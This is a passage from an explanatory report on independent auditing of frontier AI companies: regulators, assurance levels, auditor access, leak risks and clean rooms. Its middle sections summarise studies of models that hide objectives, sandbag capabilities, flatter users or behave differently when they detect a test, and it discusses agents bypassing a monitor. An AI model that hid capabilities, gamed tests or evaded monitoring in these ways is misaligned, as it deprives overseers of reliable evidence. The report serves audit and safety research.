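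Illinois and New York have also dealt with part of the funding problem by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws. States could share specialists too, since they would mostly be reading reports on the same companies.

Even a well-staffed regulator can be slow. The European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. In two years, an AI developer might replace the model under investigation several times. A regulator therefore needs the power to order urgent repairs during an investigation.

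### Governments with reasons to stay silent

A government that reads the full report may not want the public to know what is in it. It may be a major customer of the developer, want its own country's companies to stay ahead, or fear blame for missing a problem. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An official who learns that one of these companies has poor safeguards may find it easier to ask the company to fix them privately than to announce that the military bought an unsafe product.

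Governments sometimes want a software flaw to stay unfixed so that they can use it. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool to exploit it. Someone stole the tool and published it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An intelligence agency with access to AI audit reports might likewise be tempted to keep an unfixed vulnerability secret and exploit it.

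The definitions of catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws all exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer could therefore comply with these laws without assessing the dangers of lawful military use of its model, and an auditor checking only compliance would have no reason to raise them.

Supporters can reply that it is harder to stay silent about a report when several bodies have it. The Digital Services Act requires the report to go to both the Commission and a national regulator, and an American law could include a legislative committee with members from both parties. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the most dangerous passages should still stay on the developer's premises.

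A safer check is to guarantee the public a minimum of information that neither the developer nor the government can withhold. The law could require the auditor to publish whether the developer complied, which of its public safety claims were false and whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The government would hold the details, but it couldn't hide that the auditor had found a problem.

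## How much evidence an auditor needs to reach a sound conclusion

Sending a regulator the full report helps only if the auditor saw enough evidence to reach a sound conclusion. How much evidence the auditor needs depends partly on the conclusion. In the invented audit, a single agent action that never reached the monitor would disprove the developer's claim that it monitors all its agents. Proving the claim would be much harder, because even if all 500,000 actions in the ten days of logs had reached the monitor, an agent might still bypass it later, or in the project whose logs the developer withheld.

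### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor can catch mistakes but largely has to assume that the developer is honest. At the higher levels, the auditor is also meant to catch deliberate deception.

| Level and duration | Evidence the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Example of a conclusion | Rough cost |
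| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; an organisation chart; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; staff ignoring written policies; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | $300,000–$600,000 |
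| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | Carelessness; policies that staff don't follow; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | The auditor repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
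| AAL-3, high: several years | The internals of all models; training data; internal safety communications as they happen; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Records of computing power rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
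| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

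Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable, but expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but might be in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

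The cost of AAL-2 is modest compared with the harm it might prevent, though it looks high for a nonprofit. In the hypothetical audit, false reassurance costs customers $100,000 a day, so a $1 million audit that exposed the monitoring gap ten days sooner would save customers as much as it cost.

The audits of 2026 don't fit neatly into the levels. METR's researcher spent only three weeks at Anthropic, a length typical of AAL-1, but worked inside the company. Anthropic's five-year partnership with Accenture is long enough for AAL-3, but AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay. An auditor could easily advertise whichever feature sounds best, so readers need the details of an audit as well as its level.

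The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

### The case against testing only from outside

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading private models relied mainly on this kind of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it wasn't enough for a rigorous audit.

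Their main argument is that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but can't show that none does, because nobody can try every input. If an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the highest failure rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The developer in the invented audit runs at least 50,000 agent actions a day, so a 1% rate would mean at least 500 failures a day. These estimates assume that the tests resemble ordinary use.

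White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently, because the auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input push the model towards failure. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

Inspecting a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect examples of answers that don't pander, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activations show if the user said they were conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But the auditor's tool may have missed the signal, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are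 imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access carries fewer security risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the actual system would behave in practice.

That last advantage has weakened since 2024, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as the main reason to go beyond black-box tests for deception. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published in August 2026. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer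 mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and always passes when it does. A pass then lowers the chance only from 20% to 17%.

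*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) suggests that auditors train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the classifier does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently under test. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but it is a reason for the auditor not to rely much on good behaviour in tests.

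Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what models do when they don't detect that they're being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and an auditor who wants to sample real use and also anticipate new problems needs real usage logs as well as the model.

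### Experiments with planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how access affects an audit by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors with different levels of access to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams had up to three days to find the problem. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

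The result is weak evidence for giving auditors deeper access. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had two advantages, the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. One group prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and three were honest but behaved oddly in other ways. A second group of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the second group spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal activations. They judged only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly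 accusing all three honest models.

In the second phase, the investigators had up to 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models, which made them look like sandbaggers. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. The extra time may also partly explain the improvement from one to two, since the team already knew these models from the first phase.

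So an auditor with deep access can still raise false alarms, which is one more reason to let the developer check the draft.

A larger experiment partly contradicts the case for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

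With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. White-box tools raised success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with the stronger training against confessing. One white-box tool, meant to push models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

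*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained to keep a secret, such as one that acted on the user's gender but denied knowing it. The best method was again a black-box one, in which the auditor wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model finish the sentence. Inspecting the model's internals also helped, but less.

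*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, an AI agent received information about how a model's internal activations had changed after the model learned a new behaviour. This agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the models. Auditors need both versions of a model to make this comparison, so a developer that provides only the finished model leaves out valuable evidence.

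The results of these experiments conflict less than they seem to, because "black-box" refers to different kinds of access. The successful black-box tools let the auditor write part of the model's answer, or make the model continue a text outside the usual chat format. Cywiński and colleagues note that some of the methods they count as black-box go beyond standard access. A contract that promises black-box access could therefore give an auditor much less access than these experiments used, so it should list what the auditor can do.

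Developers who fear theft should find this list fairly easy to accept, because none of the extra functions lets the auditor copy the model's weights. Adding these functions is probably the easiest improvement to make, though they don't replace white-box access. The auditing agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent or an experienced human might make better use of the white-box tools. AuditBench also planted these behaviours through extra training, and a flaw that arises during ordinary training may leave different traces.

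On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who finds nothing in such a model has therefore learned little, with or without white-box access.

### Evidence about the company

An auditor couldn't find the monitoring gap in the invented audit by studying only the model, however thoroughly, because the fault is in how a scheduling tool starts the agents. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one part of a company as representative of the whole. An auditor may approve the flagship product while a riskier internal version runs with broader permissions. Or the public product may have strong security while the servers that store the weights don't.

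Finding such problems takes other kinds of evidence. Decision records show who approved a release and whether anyone overrode a failed test. Incident logs show which safeguards have failed in practice. In the invented audit, an email proved that engineers had known about the gap since March, which no test of the model could have shown.

Interviews help the auditor make sense of the evidence. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". An engineer can explain in five minutes which of 40 monitoring settings matters. But auditors who spend months among the staff may come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". To guard against this, someone who never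 worked inside the company could review the conclusions before the auditor signs them.

The auditor also has to establish that the model it tested is the one people use. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors do this by developing statistical signatures of models. In a simple version, the auditor might send the same few hundred prompts to the test copy and the public product and compare how often each gives particular answers. A clear difference would suggest that the developer gave the auditor a different version from the public one. At AAL-4, the hardware would help verify which model it was running.

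Even if the public product uses the model the auditor tested, the developer might loosen a filter, connect a new tool or change the hidden instructions that the model receives with each request. Any of these changes could make an accurate audit misleading within days. The report should therefore list the settings the auditor tested and the changes that would invalidate its conclusions.

### Turning access into evidence

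Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared 12 days after Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access. It distinguishes access from evidence and raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three tasks: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. Access mainly helps with collecting evidence, so an auditor who works on-site can still ask the wrong question or misread the answer.

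AuditBench has clear examples of an agent not using a tool and of an agent not following up on what a tool found. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool to make a model continue raw text, it never used it. In another case, the output of a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, a directly relevant clue because the model's hidden fault was cheating on coding tests. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the fault.

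*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple check, which is to state the exact claim, identify what the test measured, and see whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Safety tests also give weak support for broad claims. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to draw conclusions that reach much beyond the specific settings of a test.

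Auditing skill may be scarcer than access. Stein and colleagues studied nine high-risk industries and recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internals. Private auditors could do most of the other work under public supervision. This is a reasonable way to handle sensitive evidence, but it is unproven because the researchers didn't measure which arrangement produces better audits.

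### Reporting what the auditor did not see

Every audit leaves some evidence unexamined. Sometimes the developer refuses access, and sometimes the material arrives too late, as some transcripts did in the Hugging Face investigation. Financial auditors have standard terms for such gaps, and AI auditors could borrow most of them:

| Term | Meaning | Possible wording in the invented audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
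| Scope limitation | The auditor could not examine something relevant | "The developer did not provide one project's logs." |
| Qualified opinion | The conclusion holds except for a stated part | "Except for that project, which the auditor could not assess, 62% of agent actions reached the monitor." |
| Disclaimer of opinion | Too much is missing for any conclusion | "The auditor reaches no conclusion about monitoring in that project." |
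| Adverse inference | The auditor counts an unjustified refusal against the developer | "The developer gave no adequate reason for withholding the logs, so the auditor treats that project as unmonitored." |

Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion if the effects of the gap could be material but not pervasive, and gives no opinion (a disclaimer) if they could be both material and pervasive. AS 3105, the PCAOB's standard for American audits, is stricter when the client significantly restricts the audit, in which case the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

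That rule would suit AI audits, because a developer that withholds important evidence shouldn't be able to advertise a nearly clean opinion. But an auditor shouldn't use a disclaimer to avoid reporting a problem it has already found. The withheld logs make the 38% figure uncertain, but nothing in them could make it true that the developer monitors every agent, so the auditor should still call that claim false, without qualification.

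The auditor can often put limits on the uncertainty. Suppose the developer reveals that the withheld project contained 100,000 agent actions. The unmonitored share would be 190,000 out of 600,000 (32%) if all of them reached the monitor, and 290,000 out of 600,000 (48%) if none did. The auditor can publish this range without guessing why the developer refused. To calculate it, the auditor needs only the size of the missing part, which developers should have to disclose even when they withhold the contents.

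An auditor can reasonably treat a developer's refusal to share its logs as evidence against the developer if developers with bad logs refuse more often than developers with good ones. That inference isn't reasonable if the law forbids the auditor to see the logs, or if nobody kept any, although a missing log may be a failing in itself. The auditor should first offer a safer way to examine the logs, such as reading them at the developer's office, because a developer that still refuses has a much weaker excuse.

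The inference also depends on whether other developers share such logs. A refusal is much more suspicious if most of them do, but it is only weak evidence about what the logs contain if they all routinely refuse.

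## What rivals and attackers could gain from a report or an auditor

The more evidence an auditor sees, the more the auditor could lose or pass on, and anyone can read a published report. Even Brundage and colleagues, who support outside audits, accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential.

Information can leak through the report or the auditor. Redacting a secret from the report does not remove it from the auditor's memory, laptop or files.

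Rivals and attackers also want different details. In the invented audit, the name of the scheduling tool would help an attacker get around the monitor but would hardly help a competitor build a better model. A description of the developer's training methods would be very useful to a competitor but of little use to most attackers. The March email would embarrass the developer but help neither group.

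### Four kinds of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence an outside reviewer might examine into four categories: structural, procedural, operational and technical. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* applies these categories to internal auditors and, for each one, weighs the security risk of sharing the evidence against what the audit loses without it.

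| Evidence | Examples | Security risk of sharing it | What the audit loses without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Low; mostly embarrassment if it leaks | The auditor can't plan the audit properly or judge how the company governs itself |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Moderate; knowing how a safeguard works makes it easier to bypass | The auditor can judge only what the company intends, not whether it designed its safeguards well |
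| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, walkthroughs of daily work | Medium to high; may reveal which safeguards staff ignore or work around | The auditor can't tell whether the safeguards work in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results, details of servers and networks | Highest; stolen weights could enable catastrophic misuse | The auditor can say nothing reliable about the model, and much less about the systems around it |

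Structural evidence is the easy case, and the paper recommends giving auditors unrestricted access to it. But the evidence auditors need most for the hardest questions would usually also do the most harm if it leaked.

Some useful audits need no technical evidence. METR reviewed how OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to make it dangerous. METR used only documentation and was able to recommend improvements to the method, though this kind of review can't confirm the test results.

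The categories are only a rough guide to sensitivity. Homewood and colleagues class ordinary access to a model through its public interface as technical, but nobody needs to keep that secret. They also rate the confidentiality of internal reports as low, even though these can include incident details. That seems too low, because an incident report in the invented audit could name the scheduling tool and explain the bypass. A developer should therefore decide how to protect a document based on its contents rather than its type.

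### Outside auditors

The internal-audit paper rates the security risk as low when a company's own employees do the auditing, medium when they share the work with outside specialists, and high when an outside firm does nearly all of it. Employees already work on the company's secured systems, whereas the company usually has to send sensitive data to an outside firm. The researchers assigned these ratings by judgement rather than by counting leaks.

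Embedded auditors fall somewhere between employees and ordinary outside auditors. They can work on the developer's computers, so files don't have to leave the building. But they may later work for a competitor.

A developer can reduce the risk by letting only its own auditors see the most sensitive evidence and having them answer the outside auditors' questions. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk worked partly this way. According to the internal-audit paper, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but the outside auditor has to trust the developer more.

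Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms, consultancies and security specialists as highly capable of handling sensitive information, but low in AI expertise. They rate evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research high in expertise and medium in handling secrets. A developer that wants both strong expertise and strong security may need to hire two organisations, which also gives more people access to its sensitive information.

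### Attacks after publication

Research on software vulnerabilities gives the best available evidence about what attackers learn from a published flaw. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to use them is suspicious. The researchers matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, and classified each vulnerability in each period as secret, published without a patch (a software repair), or patched.

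They then compared how attacks changed on published and still-secret vulnerabilities, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer. But the table behind this estimate appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published vulnerabilities fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, and the calculation treats this fall of 1.96 as a rise. Correcting the sign reduces the estimate to about 0.25, which is less than the reported standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero.

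A separate calculation in the same paper, which allows for lasting differences between vulnerabilities, puts the increase at 0.11 attacks a day.

Secrecy did not prevent attacks. Attackers targeted secret vulnerabilities in 37 of 214 observations (17%), and published but unpatched ones in 59 of 713 (8%), where an observation is one vulnerability in one period. This doesn't show that secrecy attracts attackers, because the sample includes only flaws that somebody eventually published, and some of them may have become known because of the attacks.

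The study has serious limits. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities, and the honeypots recorded attempted attacks rather than damage. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which are probably the ones an AI developer should fear most.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on real organisations under full disclosure, in which everyone learns about a flaw at once, and limited disclosure, in which the software's maker learns first and has time to repair it. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. But it did not change the total number of attacks, according to Temple University's summary of the study. Attackers were more active early on and then stopped sooner.

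An earlier version of this research, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. It found that immediate disclosure slightly increased the share of targets that attackers reached and slightly reduced the total volume of attacks.

In the 2015 study, full disclosure did more harm when people were reporting many other vulnerabilities, perhaps because defenders had less time for each one. Attackers might get the same advantage if a law made every AI developer publish its annual audit in the same month, so spreading the dates out would be safer.

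These results suggest that the earlier comparison of publishing and waiting should count only the risk that publication adds. The comparison assumed a 5% chance of a $100 million loss if the full report came out before the repair, and ignored the chance of an attack if the report stayed secret. If attackers have a 2% chance of discovering the bypass themselves during the 60 days, publication adds 3 percentage points of risk, or $3 million in expected losses. Waiting is still better, because it costs other developers only $2 million. But if attackers have a 4% chance, publication adds only $1 million in expected losses, and the developer should publish at once.

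Secrecy helps most when a flaw is hard to find without the report. An auditor could estimate the difficulty by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the findings to look for the flaw with only the access an attacker would likely have. If the colleague finds it in an afternoon, withholding the report offers little protection.

### How publication affects repairs

Publishing a flaw can also get it fixed sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied reports from SecurityFocus, a public database, and CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. They estimated that disclosure made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

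That is a large effect. If a company has a 1% chance each day of finishing a repair, it has an even chance of fixing the flaw within 69 days. If the daily chance rises to 2.5%, that time falls to about 27 days. The true effect may be smaller, because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish early and may pick ones that companies would have fixed quickly anyway.

Companies also patched flaws faster when CERT disclosed them, according to an earlier version of the study that Arora and colleagues cite. A developer might likewise respond faster to a finding from an organisation whose opinion its customers respect.

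Part of the pressure on companies to write safer software comes from investors. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a company lost about 0.6% of its stock market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its products.

Economists have used theory to look for the best disclosure policy. Arora, Telang and Xu (2004) concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that a deadline can push companies to fix flaws sooner. Nizovtsev and Thursby showed in *To Disclose or Not?* that full public disclosure is best for society under some conditions. Both results count against applying one rule to every flaw, though neither settles what an AI auditor should do.

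Patches can help attackers too. In the honeypot study, the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. The researchers think that patches gave attackers useful information, and that attackers expected many users to install them late. Large companies can also be slow to install patches. The internal-audit paper mentions Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented incident-handling policies but still failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in 2017.

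### Flaws in AI systems

Unlike most software companies in these studies, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a new safeguard for every user at once. Attackers therefore can't rely on users being slow to install it.

Some flaws are harder to fix because they are part of what the model learned in training. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but nobody can identify a line that makes a model give dangerous advice when a question is worded a certain way. The developer can block that wording with a filter, but similar wordings may still work. Retraining the model takes longer and may create new weaknesses. The internal-audit paper notes that filters and refusals miss some dangerous requests, and that confidence in them declines as attackers develop new techniques.

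Repairs are therefore often partial. In the invented virus test, the technique still worked once in 20 attempts after the repair, which might be enough for an attacker willing to keep asking.

This makes the deadlines used in software security harder to apply. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. This works when the maker can fix the flaw in time, but if an AI developer can't, publishing the method after 90 days may put people at risk while the developer has no realistic way to protect them.

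However, many flaws that auditors find are in the company's ordinary software and procedures. In the invented audit, for example, engineers could probably close the monitoring gap within weeks. The research on software vulnerabilities applies fairly well to a flaw like this. An auditor who finds a flaw should therefore determine whether it is in the model or in the systems around it before agreeing to any delay.

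Fewer people could exploit the monitoring gap than a flaw in widely used software, since an attacker would first need access to the developer's internal agents. But an agent might also exploit the gap on its own. Developers train models on public text, so a published account of the bypass could end up in a future model's training data. Nobody knows how likely a model is to use such information, but the possibility is another reason to repair the gap before publishing the details.

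The 40-day average before a first attack is also more than 20 years old. AI models can now help people turn a written description into a working attack, so defenders probably have much less time.

None of these studies measures what competitors learn from a report. Competitors also read research papers, test each other's products and hire each other's staff, so they may already know some details that a developer considers secret. Other details lose their value quickly. A release schedule, which Homewood and colleagues mention as commercially sensitive, is worthless to a rival once the model is on sale.

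### Leaks by inspectors and advisers

A scandal at KPMG, a large accounting firm, shows how confidential information can leak through people. In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) alleges that the firm altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about planned inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The information came from PCAOB staff who wanted jobs at KPMG, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the former head of KPMG's US audit practice $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

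Here the inspector's staff leaked information to the company under inspection. This could easily happen in AI, where a researcher at a small nonprofit may hope for a much better-paid job at the developer. A developer that knew which logs the auditor planned to sample could clean them up first. Such a leak would harm the public more than the developer, because people would rely on an audit that the developer had rigged.

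The PwC case is closer to what AI developers fear. Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, advised the Australian Treasury on new laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. He had signed confidentiality agreements but shared the government's plans with colleagues, who used them to win business from companies that wanted to get around the laws. The regulator of Australian tax advisers barred him for two years. PwC later sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

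Collins was an adviser rather than an auditor, but some AI auditors will share his firm's conflict of interest. The firm was learning the government's secrets while selling advice to companies that could profit from them. A consultancy that audits one AI developer and helps others build or sell AI products has a similar temptation, even if the individual auditors are honest. A small nonprofit that sells no consulting has less reason to misuse what it learns.

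Neither scandal shows how often such leaks happen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. The figure isn't specific to auditors, and nobody can calculate a rate per firm from it without knowing how many outside firms had access. It also leaves out any incidents that companies never discovered or disclosed.

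They also attribute the 2019 theft of customer data from Capital One, an American bank, to an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review. But the US Justice Department said that Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, built a tool to search for badly configured accounts and used it to break into them. If so, the theft is a poor example of a leak by an auditor.

### The record for AI auditors

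The case for worrying about AI auditors in particular rests largely on comparisons with other industries, which is where Homewood and colleagues find their examples. The concerns Reuters reported in October 2026 were about what evaluators might take to rivals in future.

Attackers can get an AI company's data by breaking into one of its suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers, and copied some users' names and email addresses. An audit firm's computers could be vulnerable in the same way.

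Employees can leak far more. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The internal-audit paper says that Anthropic had 1,300 employees in 2025, so five embedded auditors would have added less than 0.4% to the number of insiders. That percentage probably understates the added risk, because an auditor may see the work of many teams while most employees see only their own. But a developer that trusts hundreds of engineers with its training methods can't easily claim that five carefully vetted auditors are too risky.

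Suppose the invented audit costs $1 million and finds the monitoring gap 60 days before the developer would have revealed it, which saves customers $6 million in losses from misplaced trust. If a leak by the auditor would cost the developer $200 million, the audit is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 2.5%. An auditor who also had a copy of the model weights could cause a much larger loss, so the chance would have to be much lower. The weights wouldn't help the auditor find this gap, so the auditor shouldn't have them.

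Nobody can yet show that fewer than 2.5% of audits lead to a leak. Auditors would have to complete about 120 comparable audits without a leak before anyone could be 95% confident of this. At ten audits a year, that would take 12 years, and even then some leaks might not have been discovered. The public did not learn what Collins had done until January 2023, about seven years after PwC began using the Treasury's plans to win clients.

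## How secure access arrangements protect evidence, and what they cannot protect

Nobody knows how often AI auditors will leak, but developers can limit what an auditor can take away. Most of the methods come from long-standing practice in law, finance and company mergers. Others rely on encryption and are still experimental. All of them affect how freely the auditor can work, and some let the developer watch the audit more closely than it should.

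### Contracts, laptops and clean rooms

The simplest protection is a confidentiality contract, in which the auditor promises not to disclose or reuse what the developer shows it, and owes damages if it does. Brundage and colleagues want the contract to cover how the auditor may use and store information, and when the developer may restrict or revoke access. They also suggest professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle secrets.

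A contract can't physically stop a leak, so it works mainly through the threat of a lawsuit. If a leak cost the developer $200 million and the auditor were a nonprofit with $5 million in the bank, the developer could recover at most 2.5% of its loss unless the auditor had insurance. The developer would also have to prove who leaked, which is hard when hundreds of its own employees knew the same secret.

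The threat of damages can also deter auditors from reporting their findings. If the contract defines everything the auditor learns as confidential, it covers the findings too, and a nonprofit that fears bankruptcy will probably leave out anything it isn't sure it can disclose. The contract should therefore explicitly exempt findings and reserve the largest damages for disclosure of specific secrets.

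A developer can also lend the auditor a monitored laptop and require its use on site. The laptop can block copying and record every document the auditor opens. This protects files fairly well, but the auditor can still remember details such as which training method failed.

The developer can also see from the laptop's records what the auditor is looking for. In the invented audit, an auditor who searched the company's email for the name of the scheduling tool would reveal the finding. Staff could then prepare an explanation, or delete messages, before the auditor asked about them. It would be safer for an outside custodian to hold these records and open them only after a suspected leak. The auditor also needs somewhere to write notes and drafts that the developer can't read.

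Companies planning a merger can use a more elaborate arrangement. They may need to compare prices and customers, but they will be competitors again if the deal fails, so they can give the data to a clean team. Its members may read the data but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. The team works in a clean room, which is an isolated office or computer system, and passes on only its conclusions. It might report that the merger would save $40 million a year on shipping.

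In an AI audit, a clean team could read about the developer's training methods while the rest of the audit firm, which may also work for rivals, saw only the conclusions. The developer would have to trust the team, and both sides would have to trust whoever checked the information the team released.

The comparison with mergers does not hold at this last step. Both companies in a merger usually want the deal, so the checker has little reason to remove an inconvenient conclusion, but an AI developer may have a very good reason to do so. If the developer's lawyers approve every page that leaves the room, they can veto the report, whatever the contract says about editorial independence. A neutral checker with a short list of specific secrets to look for would be much better.

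### Splitting the audit between people

Compartmentalisation means different auditors examine different parts of the company, so no single leaker can reveal everything. In the invented audit, one person might read the logs, another the scheduling tool's settings and a third the emails, but the full finding depends on all three.

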